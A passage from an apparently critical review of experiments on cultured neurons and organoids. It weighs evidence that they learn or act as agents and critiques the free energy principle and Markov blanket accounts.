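Sinapayen and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs no reward signal and no search. It relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that biologists have found in species from insects to humans. The connection, or synapse, from one neuron to another becomes stronger if the first neuron fires shortly before the second, and weaker if it fires shortly after. The effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows, and is small when the gap is much more than 20 milliseconds.

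A version of the rule that Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Autopoiesis*, used in simulations can be written as

Δw = +A × 0.95^Δt if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −A × 0.95^Δt if the receiving neuron fires first

where Δw is the change in the strength of the synapse, A is the largest possible change and Δt is the gap in milliseconds. Suppose pulses arrive every 10 milliseconds, each pulse makes an input neuron fire, and an output neuron fires 4 milliseconds later. The synapse between them gains 0.81A. If the stimulation continues, the input neuron fires again 6 milliseconds after the output neuron did, and the synapse loses 0.74A, which leaves a gain of only 0.08A. If the output neuron's spike stops the stimulation, the second input spike never comes and the synapse keeps the whole gain. Counting only these neighbouring spikes, a synapse that helps to end the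 stimulation grows about ten times as fast as one that doesn't.

When an output spike starts the stimulation, the input neuron tends to fire just after the output neuron, and the same rule weakens the synapse between them. The network as a whole then comes to do more of what stops the stimulation and less of what starts it, though each synapse responds only to the timing of its own two neurons.

Sinapayen and colleagues simulated a network of 100 neurons, which learned a version of Shahaf and Marom's harder task in 18 of 20 runs, after about three minutes on average. The success was partly superficial, because the zone that was supposed to stay quiet became as active overall as the other zone and only fired at different moments. They then reduced network-wide bursts and added a penalty, briefly stimulating almost the whole network whenever the wrong zone fired. With both changes, the firing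 rates of the two zones separated as intended.

The simulations show that the rule is sufficient for this kind of learning, but applying it to living cultures raises a problem. The simulated pulses arrived 100 or 1,000 times a second, whereas Le Feber's team sent one every three to five seconds. At that rate the next pulse comes far too late to weaken a synapse, so switching off the stimulation does not protect the synapse. The two-neuron mechanism does not span the interval between pulses, though activity that echoes around the network after each pulse might. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge a related mismatch. One of their effects should require at least 20 pulses a second according to a two-neuron calculation, yet they saw it in cultures at one pulse a second.

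### Acting on a stimulus or ignoring it

Masumori and colleagues tested the idea in very small rat cultures of 47 to 110 cells. A virtual robot moved towards a wall, and the cells received pulses when it got close. If more than five of ten output neurons fired in the right time window, the robot turned round and the pulses stopped. The team chose output neurons that initially responded too weakly to turn the robot. In six experiments with three cultures, the time to turn fell quickly and stayed low. In a comparison condition, where the pulses stopped at random moments, there was no such improvement.

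A harder task used a real two-wheeled robot in a square arena. Only two of five experiments succeeded, where success meant cutting the time needed to get away from a wall by at least 30 per cent.

In the failed experiments and the random condition, the directly stimulated neurons fired as much as before, but the rest of the network responded less to the pulses. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For the three failed robot experiments, the paper reports p = 0.023 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but with three pairs of values that test cannot produce a p-value below 0.125. The analysis must have counted something other than experiments, perhaps individual neurons, and neurons in the same dish are not independent.

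A simulation reproduced the pattern, provided that the weakening half of the plasticity rule was somewhat stronger than the strengthening half. Under that condition, synapses from the stimulated neurons grew when the network could stop the pulses and shrank when it couldn't. If the weakening was too strong, almost all the synapses faded and the network learned nothing. *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes a third way to avoid a stimulus, found in further simulations. When one input reliably preceded another, inhibitory neurons learned to suppress the response to the second.

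Masumori and colleagues interpret this as a primitive boundary between self and non-self, separating inputs that the network can control from inputs that it can't. They also describe the avoidance as a kind of intrinsic motivation. This interpretation has some merit, because a system that reaches the same end by different means, acting where it can and ignoring the stimulus where it can't, looks more like an agent than one with a single fixed response. However, a weaker response to a repeated input is also ordinary sensory adaptation, which happens throughout the nervous system, and Masumori and colleagues make this connection themselves.

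The simulations weaken the case for agency further. A hundred simulated neurons with one local rule show both kinds of avoidance. If such a program is not an agent, then non-agents can readily produce this behaviour, and seeing it in a dish should raise the odds of agency only slightly. There is also little sign that stopping the pulses is good for the culture. The philosopher Martin Mose Bentzen points out in *Black boxes on wheels* (2016), a critique of culture-controlled robots, that cultures need nourishment but that published studies do not link its supply to training, so a culture is fed whether or not it succeeds at the task.

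### Whether anyone can reward a culture

Researchers describe Shahaf and Marom's protocol in conflicting ways. Yaron and colleagues say it shows learning without any external reward mechanism. Le Feber and colleagues call the removal of the stimulus the reward. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* classes the protocol as supervised learning, in which a teacher specifies the correct output. Psychologists call it "negative reinforcement" when a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes a stimulus. By that definition the cultures did receive reinforcement, but they lacked a separate reward signal, such as the one dopamine provides in a brain.

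The same ambiguity affects an argument about DishBrain. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) replies to the complaint that computer programs had learned Pong years earlier. Those programs used reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions to increase a numerical reward. According to the paper, reinforcement learning cannot explain what the cultures did, because "no one knows what any given in vitro neuronal network finds rewarding". The free energy principle, by contrast, identifies surprise and unpredictability as what such a network finds aversive.

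Seven years earlier, Bentzen had drawn a more sceptical conclusion from the same premise. Reinforcement learning requires knowing what the learner prefers, and nobody knows what a culture prefers, if it prefers anything. Bentzen concluded that researchers cannot train cultures by reinforcement, and doubted that cultures learn at all. The premise supports neither conclusion very well. Something may work as a reward even if nobody knows in advance what it is, and an experimenter can look for it by making a stimulus depend on a behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour becomes more common.

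The argument of Friston and colleagues also treats reward and punishment differently, although in reinforcement learning a punishment is just a negative reward. If the random pulses after a miss are aversive, and cultures change their firing in ways that make the pulses rarer, then a reinforcement learner with a penalty for random pulses would behave in the same way. The free energy account may explain why the pulses are aversive, which reinforcement learning takes as given. That would be a real advantage, but it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a description of the behaviour. Later work from the same company openly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. In the grid-world study, which shares an author with the 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues compute a "reward" of +2 for reaching food and −0.2 for hitting a wall.

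In this usage "punishment" and "aversive" describe an effect on behaviour. They don't imply that the pulses hurt.

### Three rival explanations of the feedback

If the cultures did learn Pong from feedback, there are at least three possible explanations. Kagan and colleagues set out to test the first, that cultures avoid input they cannot predict. The second is that the pulses after a miss act as punishment because they are strong or long-lasting, and would do so even if they were perfectly regular. The third is that the cultures avoid nothing, and the two feedback stimuli have different physical effects on synapses.

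The third explanation is plausible because the short, rapid burst after a hit differed in almost every respect from the scattered pulses after a miss. Rapid trains of pulses are a standard way to alter synapses. Yaron and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which such trains strengthened some pathways in a culture and weakened others. A burst right after a hit might strengthen whichever connections had just been active, including those that moved the paddle to the ball, while scattered pulses after a miss might disrupt the connections that caused it. The feedback would then work because of its timing and physical form rather than its predictability.

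Simple stimulation avoidance fits the DishBrain results poorly. A hit delivered ten pulses through each of eight electrodes, or 80 in all, while a miss delivered only about 20. By that count, a culture that avoided stimulation should have learned to miss. Avoidance should have favored missing even more in the condition where a miss brought no stimulation, yet those cultures did not play worse than at rest. Strength or duration may matter more than the number of pulses, but the theory would then need to specify how.

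Different controls would separate these explanations, and also a fourth possibility, that pulses alter the cells whatever the cells have been doing:

| Explanation | A second culture receives copies of the pulses | Every miss brings the same pulse pattern | Pulses after a miss are weak and brief | Hits bring no burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultures avoid unpredictable input | Only the player improves | Learning fades as the pattern becomes familiar | Learning continues | Learning continues |
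| Strong pulses punish misses | Only the player improves | Learning continues | Learning weakens | Learning continues |
| The burst strengthens connections active during a hit | Only the player improves | Learning continues | Learning continues | Learning disappears |
| Pulses alter the cells regardless of their activity | Both cultures change alike | Little difference | The change may shrink | The change may shrink |

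The second control is the most informative about the free energy account, because it can vary only whether the culture could come to predict the pulses, while keeping their number, strength and average timing the same. DishBrain's own conditions provide no data for the last three columns, because the team always changed the consequences of hits and misses together.

Later measurements of connectivity have the same weakness as the original recordings. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2023), in *On Complex Network Dynamics of an In-Vitro Neuronal System*, compared 248 DishBrain game sessions with 147 rest sessions, using 30 representative recording channels. Correlations between channels grew during game sessions but not during rest sessions. All four explanations predict that difference, because only the playing cultures received pulses.

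### Where the learning happens

After DishBrain, several groups reported that cultures or organoids could do more demanding things. In each case something improved, but it was not always the tissue. Zhou and colleagues provide a useful notation for the problem:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the information from the task, and e is the encoder, the software that turns x into stimulation. The tissue, b, transforms the stimulation into spikes, and the decoder, d, turns the spikes into an output, y. Learning can take place in the encoder, the tissue or the decoder. The experimenters can also improve the result by trying many encoders and decoders and keeping the best.

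In reservoir computing, all the learning takes place in the decoder. Lindell, Ramstad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Information Encoding and Decoding in In-Vitro Neural Networks on Micro Electrode Arrays* that the reservoir can be any system that responds differently to different inputs, and mention one study that used a bucket of water. Motors disturbed the water in patterns that stood for the input, a camera filmed the waves, and a small artificial network, the decoder, learned to classify the pictures. The water did not learn, but it helped by spreading the inputs out into patterns that were easier to tell apart.

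Braille recognition by organoids is a case of this kind. In 2025 Tianyi Liu and colleagues at the University of Bristol converted readings from an artificial touch sensor into electrical stimulation for human forebrain organoids and classified the responses. They identified Braille letters with 61 per cent accuracy from one organoid and 83 per cent from three combined. The results were not fed back to the organoids, so the organoids had no means of learning the task. Combining organoids gave the classifier more responses to use, much as adding cameras above the bucket does. The result shows that organoid responses carry information about the stimulus, but it is not evidence that the tissue learned or has agency.

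The experimenters' choices can account for most of a robot's behaviour. Bentzen quotes a 2005 study in which the researchers chose the outputs to make the behaviour as close as possible to obstacle avoidance. They needed only a site where more stimulation produced more spikes, and software could then slow the wheel on the appropriate side. Bentzen argues that the culture in such a system is a channel for signals, and that the robot would work better without it. This criticism applies to robots whose performance depends on a connection found beforehand. It is weaker when performance is poor at first and improves while the arrangement stays fixed, as in the experiments by Masumori's team.

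In early 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, presented a culture of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. Both the game and the software were far more complicated than in the Pong experiment. A conventional reinforcement-learning program adjusted the software between the game and the cells during play, so an improving score could reflect learning by the program, the cells or both. One way to separate these would be to freeze the software on both the input and output sides of the cells partway through training and check whether the score keeps rising. The test would need several cultures, compared with others that receive the same feedback at the wrong times. Showing that play collapses without the cells' spikes wouldn't be enough, because the water classifier would also collapse if someone unplugged the camera. Without the freezing test, the demonstration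 shows that living cells can form part of a system that learns Doom, but not how much of the learning happens in the cells.

Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, connected mouse cortical organoids to a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. The organoid's activity pushed the cart from side to side, and the aim was to keep the pole upright. In one condition, a reinforcement-learning program chose which rapid training pulses to deliver to the organoid, based on how well its earlier choices had worked. In another, the pulses were chosen at random, and in a third there were none. For most organoids, the program's choices led to better balancing than random pulses or no pulses.

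In this experiment, the program learns which pulses help, and the tissue changes in response to them. The tissue need not represent the goal for its performance to improve. Bakkum, Chao and Potter's experiment had the same structure. Both experiments show that tissue can acquire a useful response and keep it for a while. But the software compares outcomes with a goal, and that comparison is the part of the process most relevant to agency.

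### Selecting from 1,296 settings

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem of a learning decoder by keeping the encoder, decoder and feedback rules fixed throughout each trial of their grid-world task, so improvement within a trial must come from the cultures. But they chose the settings by testing 1,296 combinations of stimulation frequency, strength and timing on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. Even if every setting were useless, about 13 of the 1,296 would land in the top 1 per cent of random scores by chance.

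They reduced this risk in two ways. First, they made the 64 second-stage settings from all the combinations of a few favourable values, such as a minimum frequency of 4 pulses a second, rather than keeping only the individual winners. The final 12 are all the combinations of a still smaller set. A value that does well across many combinations is less likely to be a fluke than a single high-scoring setting. Second, they used different cultures in the second stage, and learning appeared again. However, they picked the final 12 from the second-stage results, and the best scores they report come from that same stage. Testing only those 12 settings on new cultures would give a fairer estimate of how well the settings work.

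The main evidence of learning is "agreement", the share of steps on which a culture's action matched the direction of the scent. Agreement by chance is about 33 per cent. In the top 1 per cent of results, agreement over five short episodes was 39, 33, 36, 39 and 53 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came in the final episode. In the top 10 per cent, it rose more gradually, from 35 to 42 per cent. The rise is better evidence of learning than the high level of agreement, which is guaranteed by choosing the highest scorers. That choice doesn't obviously guarantee a rise over time.

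Two controls support the role of the cells. Chips without neurons showed almost no trend, although their agreement of 7 to 10 per cent is too far below chance for them to serve as a model of random play. Zhou and colleagues also rescored the best recordings as if the three output regions had stood for different actions. On average the upward trend vanished, but about two thirds of it remained when they swapped only left and right, which suggests that the cultures had mostly learned when to go forward. Because this was a reanalysis of old recordings, it can't show whether a culture would adapt if the actions were swapped during play. No living culture received feedback unrelated to its performance, so the third and fourth explanations of DishBrain's feedback remain open here too. They are even harder to dismiss in this study because the feedback pulses went directly to the output regions as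 well as the input region.

The cultures also outscored a deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard program that learns by trial and error with an artificial neural network. With the same number of steps, they scored 1.18 times as high in one long episode and 1.25 times as high in five short ones. With up to 200 times as many episodes, the DQN reached about 75 per cent of the maximum score. The team tried about 9,500 versions of the DQN's settings, which gave it an advantage, but a DQN is a poor choice for a task this small. The scent signal has three values and there are three actions, so a table of nine numbers could hold a complete strategy, and a program that filled in such a table would probably need far fewer steps. Zhou and colleagues excluded tables because tables don't capture the complex dynamics of learning in neural networks. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of network, but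 the result therefore doesn't show that neurons learn faster than software in general.

The worst settings are as informative about agency as the best. In the bottom 1 per cent of results, agreement fell from 21 per cent to 16 per cent, which differed significantly from the flat trend on chips without cells. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as real adaptation by the neurons in a direction that didn't suit the task. If they are right, the same kinds of cells with the same feedback rules adapt towards the food under some settings and away from it under others. A hungry animal given signals in an awkward form may fail to find food, but it doesn't usually get steadily worse at looking. The direction of change seems to depend on how the stimulation happens to act on the tissue, and the experimenters searched for settings in which that direction matched their goal.

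## Describing a culture as minimising free energy

The DishBrain team expected random pulses to discourage misses because of the free energy principle. Under this principle, any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising a bound on the surprise of its inputs. Others have applied it to cultures that receive stimulation but play no game. They report that the cells infer what is causing the pulses, and they refer to the cells' "beliefs". A culture with beliefs about its surroundings would be some way towards being an agent, but whether these reports show that depends largely on what "belief" means in this vocabulary and on how many things that are plainly not agents fit the same description.

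### Surprise, free energy and the boundary

Surprise, in this technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a generative model assigns to an input. An input that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero, and the number grows as the input becomes less probable. Calculating it means adding up the probability of the input under every possible hidden cause, which is impractical for a complicated model. Variational free energy, written F, is easier to calculate and is never lower than the surprise:

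F = D[Q(s), P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Here o is the input, s is its hidden cause, and P(s | o) is the correct probability of each cause given the input, according to Bayes' theorem. Q(s) is the system's current estimate of those probabilities. D, the divergence, measures how far Q(s) is from P(s | o) and is zero only when the two match. The last term, −ln P(o), is the surprise.

Suppose that either source A or source B is active, that the two are equally likely, and that an electrode delivers a pulse with probability 0.8 if the source is A and 0.2 if it is B. The total probability of a pulse is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so when one arrives the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A is now 0.8. A system that still gives each source 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.223, which added to the surprise gives an F of about 0.916.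 If it changes its estimate to 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.693. If it instead becomes certain of A, F is 0.916, the same as if it had ignored the pulse.

F is practical because calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The joint probabilities of the pulse with A and with B are 0.4 and 0.1, so F is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which gives the same 0.916.

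Revising the estimate can lower F only as far as the surprise. To lower it further, a system has to change its model (learning) or its inputs (action). *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Friston's work, describes how he first used F to analyse brain scans. Minimising F later became a hypothesis about what brains themselves do.

The Markov blanket links free energy to physical systems. It consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Any match between inside and outside must come through the blanket. A theorist can therefore pair each average internal state with a probability distribution over external states, and treat the internal state as if it encoded that distribution, which serves as Q.

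*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) sets out three conditions for describing a system as minimising free energy, following a recent formulation by Friston and colleagues. The statistics of the whole system must be steady over the period in question, the inside and outside must be independent of each other once the state of the blanket is known, and a smooth function must relate the average internal state to the average external one. Even when these conditions hold, the claim is only that the system can be described this way. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the free energy principle to product design, says that the dynamics of a system that keeps its structure "can be modeled as if they minimize" free energy.

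### Cultures that separate two mixed signals

Blind source separation is the problem of recovering original signals from mixtures of them, without knowing in advance what the signals were or how they were mixed. A guest at a noisy party solves a version of it when following one voice among many. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) gave a version of this problem to cultures of rat cortical neurons.

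A computer generated two independent hidden signals, each of which was on about half the time. Once a second, it sent pulses through some or all of 32 electrodes. Each of the first 16 electrodes copied source 1 with a probability of 75 per cent and source 2 with a probability of 25 per cent. For the other 16, these probabilities were reversed. Each session consisted of 256 of these patterns and then about four minutes of rest, and the team ran 100 sessions over about 14 hours. The stimulation was open-loop, meaning that the culture's activity did not affect it.

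The team counted spikes between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse, which excludes most of the spikes that a pulse triggers directly. Of 1,035 usable electrodes in 23 cultures, 371 recorded stronger responses to source 1 and 345 to source 2, and the responses became more selective with training. They became much less selective in cultures treated with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many lasting changes in synapses depend on. Selectivity did not increase when every electrode copied the two sources equally often, so that the pulses gave no information about which source was on.

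The effect also lasted longer than anything in the DishBrain results. Some cultures had ten sessions and then no stimulation for 18 to 24 hours, and afterwards they were still more selective than at the start.

But a cell can be selective for one source without separating the two. An electrode in the first group delivers a pulse three times as often when only source 1 is on as when only source 2 is on, so a cell that responds to that one electrode will prefer source 1 by three to one. Most of the selective sites were at stimulating electrodes and preferred the source that those electrodes mostly carried. Isomura and colleagues looked for sites with a ratio above three, which a single electrode cannot explain, and found 94 out of 716, or 13 per cent. Noise would push some sites above three, although the number of sites above three did rise during training. The direct evidence that cells combined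 several inputs, as source separation requires, therefore comes from a minority of sites.

Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, partly addressed this difficulty. They reanalysed the same 23 cultures with a statistical model that removes the effect of the stimulation itself, and still found sites whose response to one source grew over time. The growth disappeared when they replaced the real source signals with random ones.

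Isomura and Friston also simulated an ideal Bayesian observer, a program that learns from the same pulses as efficiently as its model allows, and reported that the cultures' free energy fell as the observer's did. Calculating free energy requires a generative model, which a culture does not come with. They therefore matched the culture's learning curve to the simulated observer's and took the model's parameters from the matching point in the simulation. They also assumed that the fitted response to a source corresponded to certainty that the source was on. Since the simulated observer's model improves as it learns, some of the fall in free energy may come from the simulation. With the random signals, which again serve as a check, the accuracy component of free energy got slightly worse over time, so the real cultures must have contributed something to the fall. The cultures' responses came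 to carry information about which source was on, and the fall in free energy is one way to measure that.

### Predicting a culture's later activity

A fall in free energy that researchers calculate after an experiment is weak support for the free-energy principle. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) concede that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so finding a Bayesian description of a culture does not validate it. They therefore set a harder test, predicting a culture's later activity from its early activity.

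Their model of a culture has just two units, one for the average response of the cells that prefer source 1 and one for those that prefer source 2. Each unit adds up the pulses from the 32 electrodes, weighted by connection strengths, and turns the total into a response between 0 and 1. The activity of such a network always moves downhill on a certain cost function. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, had developed the argument that this cost function has the same form as the variational free energy of a particular generative model. Each part of the network then has a Bayesian name:

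| Part of the network model | Bayesian name | How the team estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Response of a group of cells | Belief about whether its source is on | Spike counts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Connection strengths | Belief about how the sources drive the electrodes | How often pulses and responses coincided |
| Threshold factor | Prior belief about whether the source is on | Average response in the first ten sessions |

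The cost function also implies a rule for learning. A connection strengthens when a pulse and a response coincide, as in Hebbian learning, and a balancing term limits the strengths. The team estimated the thresholds and starting strengths from sessions 1 to 10, then applied the rule to sessions 11 to 100 using the known pulses but no further recordings.

In 30 experiments with untreated cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent up to the last session. The team reports predicting more than 80 per cent of the responses in session 100. In other cultures, the team changed the mixture so that the electrodes carried either unmixed sources or an even blend, and the estimated connections again changed in a direction that lowered the corresponding free energy.

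This is a better test than fitting the model after the fact, but the figures somewhat overstate the model's success. The team sorted electrodes into the two groups by their average responses over all 100 sessions, so the later sessions partly determined which cells the model had to predict. Cells chosen this way are bound to be selective on average.

The team did not measure synaptic strengths directly. It calculated the "observed" strengths by applying a formula to the recorded responses, and the predicted strengths by applying the same formula to the predicted responses. Comparing the two is therefore largely a repeat test of the same forecast. The 4 per cent error is also a less demanding standard than it sounds, because the team divided the squared error by the squared size of the strengths, which (after rescaling to between 0 and 1) are large whether or not the culture has learned. A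 forecast in which the connections carried no information would be off by about 24 per cent if the culture had learned the mixture perfectly, and by only about 7 per cent if it had got halfway.

The 80 per cent figure needs a baseline too. The same sequence of pulses recurs in every session, so a forecast of no change after session 10 would also get many responses right. The paper's main text does not include that comparison.

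The drug experiments tested the last row of the table. In the model, a prior of 50 per cent matches the true frequency of the sources, and learning fails if the prior is 20 or 80 per cent. Isomura and colleagues reasoned that a drug that changes how readily cells fire should act like a change in the prior. Bicuculline, which blocks an inhibitory signal between neurons, raised the average response from 3.0 to 3.7 spikes per pulse in six cultures. Diazepam, which strengthens that signal, lowered it to 2.3 in seven cultures. Connections still changed under both drugs, but the cells became significantly less selective than those in untreated cultures.

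The model predicts this result, but so would anyone who thought that a network learns best at moderate excitability, without any reference to priors. A sharper test would use the measured shift in excitability to predict how much learning each culture loses. It would then try to restore learning under the drug by making the sources more or less frequent, to match the altered prior. A culture that was merely unhealthy or overexcited should not recover.

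A more basic difficulty is that the network's cost function and the free energy are the same function under two names. The model can be described without Bayesian terms, as coincidence-driven learning with a balancing term, and every one of its predictions can be derived from that description. Isomura and colleagues answer that the Bayesian reading explains why activity and learning should follow a single function, and that it fixes the balance between the two parts of the rule. They also point out that simple coincidence rules cannot separate the sources. This is a good reason to use the free-energy principle as a guide when choosing a model, but the model's successful predictions support the learning rule equally under either description.

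### From inference to beliefs and agents

As the table also shows, saying that a culture has a strong prior belief that source 1 is on means only that the cells preferring source 1 fire a lot on average. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) includes "belief" in a glossary of terms whose formal meanings can differ from their everyday ones. Isomura and Friston put "beliefs" in quotation marks when they apply the word to cultures.

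The cultures can fairly be said to have had beliefs in the formal sense, but an ordinary belief also guides action and is open to revision. Someone who believes it is raining, for example, takes an umbrella and reconsiders on seeing dry pavements. In the source-separation experiments, the researchers could use the cells' responses to work out which source was on, but the responses did not affect the culture's surroundings, and the culture had no way of using them.

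A planet's path satisfies Newton's equations, but nobody concludes that the planet solves them. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) calls it a "map-territory fallacy" to treat a system as literally performing inference because a model of inference describes it. Cultures may still differ from planets, since brains presumably do infer things, and some physical process in them must be the inference. But something beyond the equations has to distinguish systems that perform inference from those that a model of inference merely describes.

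Friston's statements vary in strength. The weakest, in *The sentient organoid?* (Friston, 2023), is that if one commits to the principle, one can describe cells, organoids and brains as minimising a bound on the surprise of their inputs. In the 2018 essay, Friston makes the stronger claim that every process with measurable, recurring characteristics must increase the evidence for its own model, and calls this "the ultimate deflationary account of everything (that exists)". Natural selection counts as inference on this account. A drop of oil in water seems to count too, since Friston uses it as an example of a system with measurable characteristics, though not "a very interesting process".

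Friston reserves the word "agents" for systems with "thick" generative models, which extend into the future and cover the consequences of the system's own actions. Such systems can choose actions according to how much surprise they expect to follow. The essay contrasts a virus with a vegan. Both infer, in the technical sense, but only the vegan has a thick model. Friston suggests that it is also plausible to call systems with such models conscious. This is not entirely consistent with the essay's glossary, which defines consciousness simply as the process of approximate Bayesian inference and so would include the virus.

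On Friston's criterion, minimising free energy is not enough for agency, and the source-separation experiments provide no evidence of what else is required. Isomura and Friston modelled each time step separately, without describing how one state leads to the next. The 2023 model also omits these transitions, so neither model can represent the consequences of an action, and neither experiment gave the cells a way to act. In *The sentient organoid?*, Friston writes that cultures can recognise causal structure "at a minimal level" and can do so while acting on their world, citing the 2018 reanalysis and DishBrain. Only DishBrain involved any action, and it did not establish that the cells had a generative model.

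Some sympathetic readers also think the vocabulary conflates distinct concepts. In *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) comment on a later paper by Friston and colleagues that uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They want to distinguish systems driven by their own internal dynamics from systems that plan to reach goals they explicitly represent. They would call a system sentient if information matters to it because it bears on the system's survival, but they warn against equating that with consciousness. They also object to "as if" language about the goals of agents that have conscious experience.

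### Which systems the description fits

The best-known objection is that the description applies to too many systems. In a 2021 paper on the "Markov blanket trick", Raja and colleagues argue that if theorists may draw a Markov blanket around a system after the fact, they can redescribe any dynamics as inference. They also argue that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the free energy principle does not apply to them.

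*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies to the second argument by accepting its logic but rejecting the premise that such systems lack blankets. It cites mathematical work in which the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches one as the system gains more dimensions, if one allows "soft" blankets, which separate the parts almost completely. A "blanket index" measures how incomplete the separation is, with zero for a perfect blanket.

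This reply may preserve the scope of the principle, but it strengthens the first complaint. If almost every large system has some sort of blanket, we learn almost nothing about a culture by finding that it has one. The index might help because it comes in degrees, but someone would have to show that agents score lower than storms or oil drops.

Another worry is whether the Markov blanket is in the model or in the world. Markov blankets began as a device in statistics. In a network of variables, the blanket of one variable is the set of others that, once known, make all the rest irrelevant to predicting it. If a statistician adds or removes variables, the blanket can change. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish this use from a later one, in which the blanket is supposed to be the actual boundary between an agent and its environment. The two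 uses share the same mathematics, but this does not show that a boundary in the model exists in the world. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, describes the first use as instrumental and the second as "seemingly realist" in a summary of the paper.

According to Friston, the blanket of an organoid consists of all the inputs that carry external stimuli and all the outputs that affect the world those stimuli come from. In an experiment on a neural culture, these inputs and outputs are electrodes that the researchers choose. The DishBrain team tried several layouts for the "up" and "down" regions. Each layout gives the tissue different active states, and so a different blanket, even though the cells do not move. The culture's physical edge plays no part in the analysis.

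In reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) places the possible readings on a continuum, from blankets as tools to blankets as real features of the world. This seems to describe accurately how scientists use models, but it does not help an argument for agency, which needs a reading near the realist end and reasons for holding it. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is harsher, arguing that even if one accepts the realist kind of blanket as a theoretical construct, it does not achieve what supporters of the principle want.

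Other critics, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), questioned the mathematics of Friston's 2013 formulation in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that of the critique's seven observations "some are correct and none confound" the principle. Much of the reply concerns whether circulating flows, in which a system cycles through its states, may connect different parts of the blanket and what lies on either side of it. It also addresses whether the internal states perform exact or only approximate inference. Friston, Da Costa and Parr still defended the principle, but with more explicit conditions than the 2013 version had.

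The 2013 paper also claimed that blankets arise wherever the parts of a system interact only over short distances. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested this claim on weakly coupled linear systems, which are simple enough to solve. According to Pearson's summary, they found that even these systems do not generally have blankets, and that blankets require a particular sparse pattern of connections.

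Pearson's own study examined a richer case, a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse to form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for material and die. They look rather like simple organisms and are about as good a candidate for a blanket as a non-living system could offer. Pearson took the flow of chemicals across each spot's edge as its blanket and measured how much the concentrations inside and outside still depended on each other once the flow was known. For a perfect blanket, this dependence would be zero. Accounting for the flow instead raised it from 0.075 to 0.130 nats.

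The dependence between the inside and the outside rose because flow depends on the difference in concentration between them. If the flow is fixed, a higher concentration inside requires a higher one outside, so each side becomes more informative about the other. When Pearson used the concentration at the edge instead of the flow, the dependence fell by only about a fifth. A band of the surroundings about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the inside from everything farther out, but Pearson points out that any short-range field would do the same, so this is not evidence of inference.

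The study tested only a few candidate blankets and used averages to represent the full interior and exterior, so a better blanket might exist. Still, the natural boundary of a lifelike thing failed the test, and the boundary that passed would pass almost anywhere, so researchers would need to check whether the edge of a culture or the set of its electrodes is a Markov blanket. A culture in training also fits the steady-state requirement poorly, because its connections change throughout the 14 hours.

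### What could prove the description wrong

Supporters of the principle often agree that no experiment could refute it. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics. To derive the path of a thrown ball from least action, a physicist has to specify the ball's mass and the forces on it. If the ball lands in the wrong place, the physicist revises those assumptions rather than the principle. The paper allows that the free energy principle may be falsifiable when someone applies it to a specific class of phenomena.

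Isomura and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that applying the principle to cells means committing to a particular "process theory", an account of how the minimising happens. Theirs was a specific network with a specific learning rule, and the recordings could have contradicted it. Had the predictions failed, they could have tried another generative model and kept the principle. The experiment was good, but the paper's title, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle*, is misleading because the team tested the network model, not the principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) classes active inference as a falsifiable process theory and mentions recent attempts to distinguish it from competing theories of cognition.

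An unfalsifiable principle can be useful, as the principle of least action is, but it cannot distinguish agents from everything else. If agents and non-agents both satisfy the description, finding that a culture satisfies it is no evidence of agency. Some theorists who use the same mathematics accept this. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, treats Markov blankets and active inference as ways to redescribe agency once there is an account of it, not as the foundation for that account. It explicitly denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive, autonomous or an agent.

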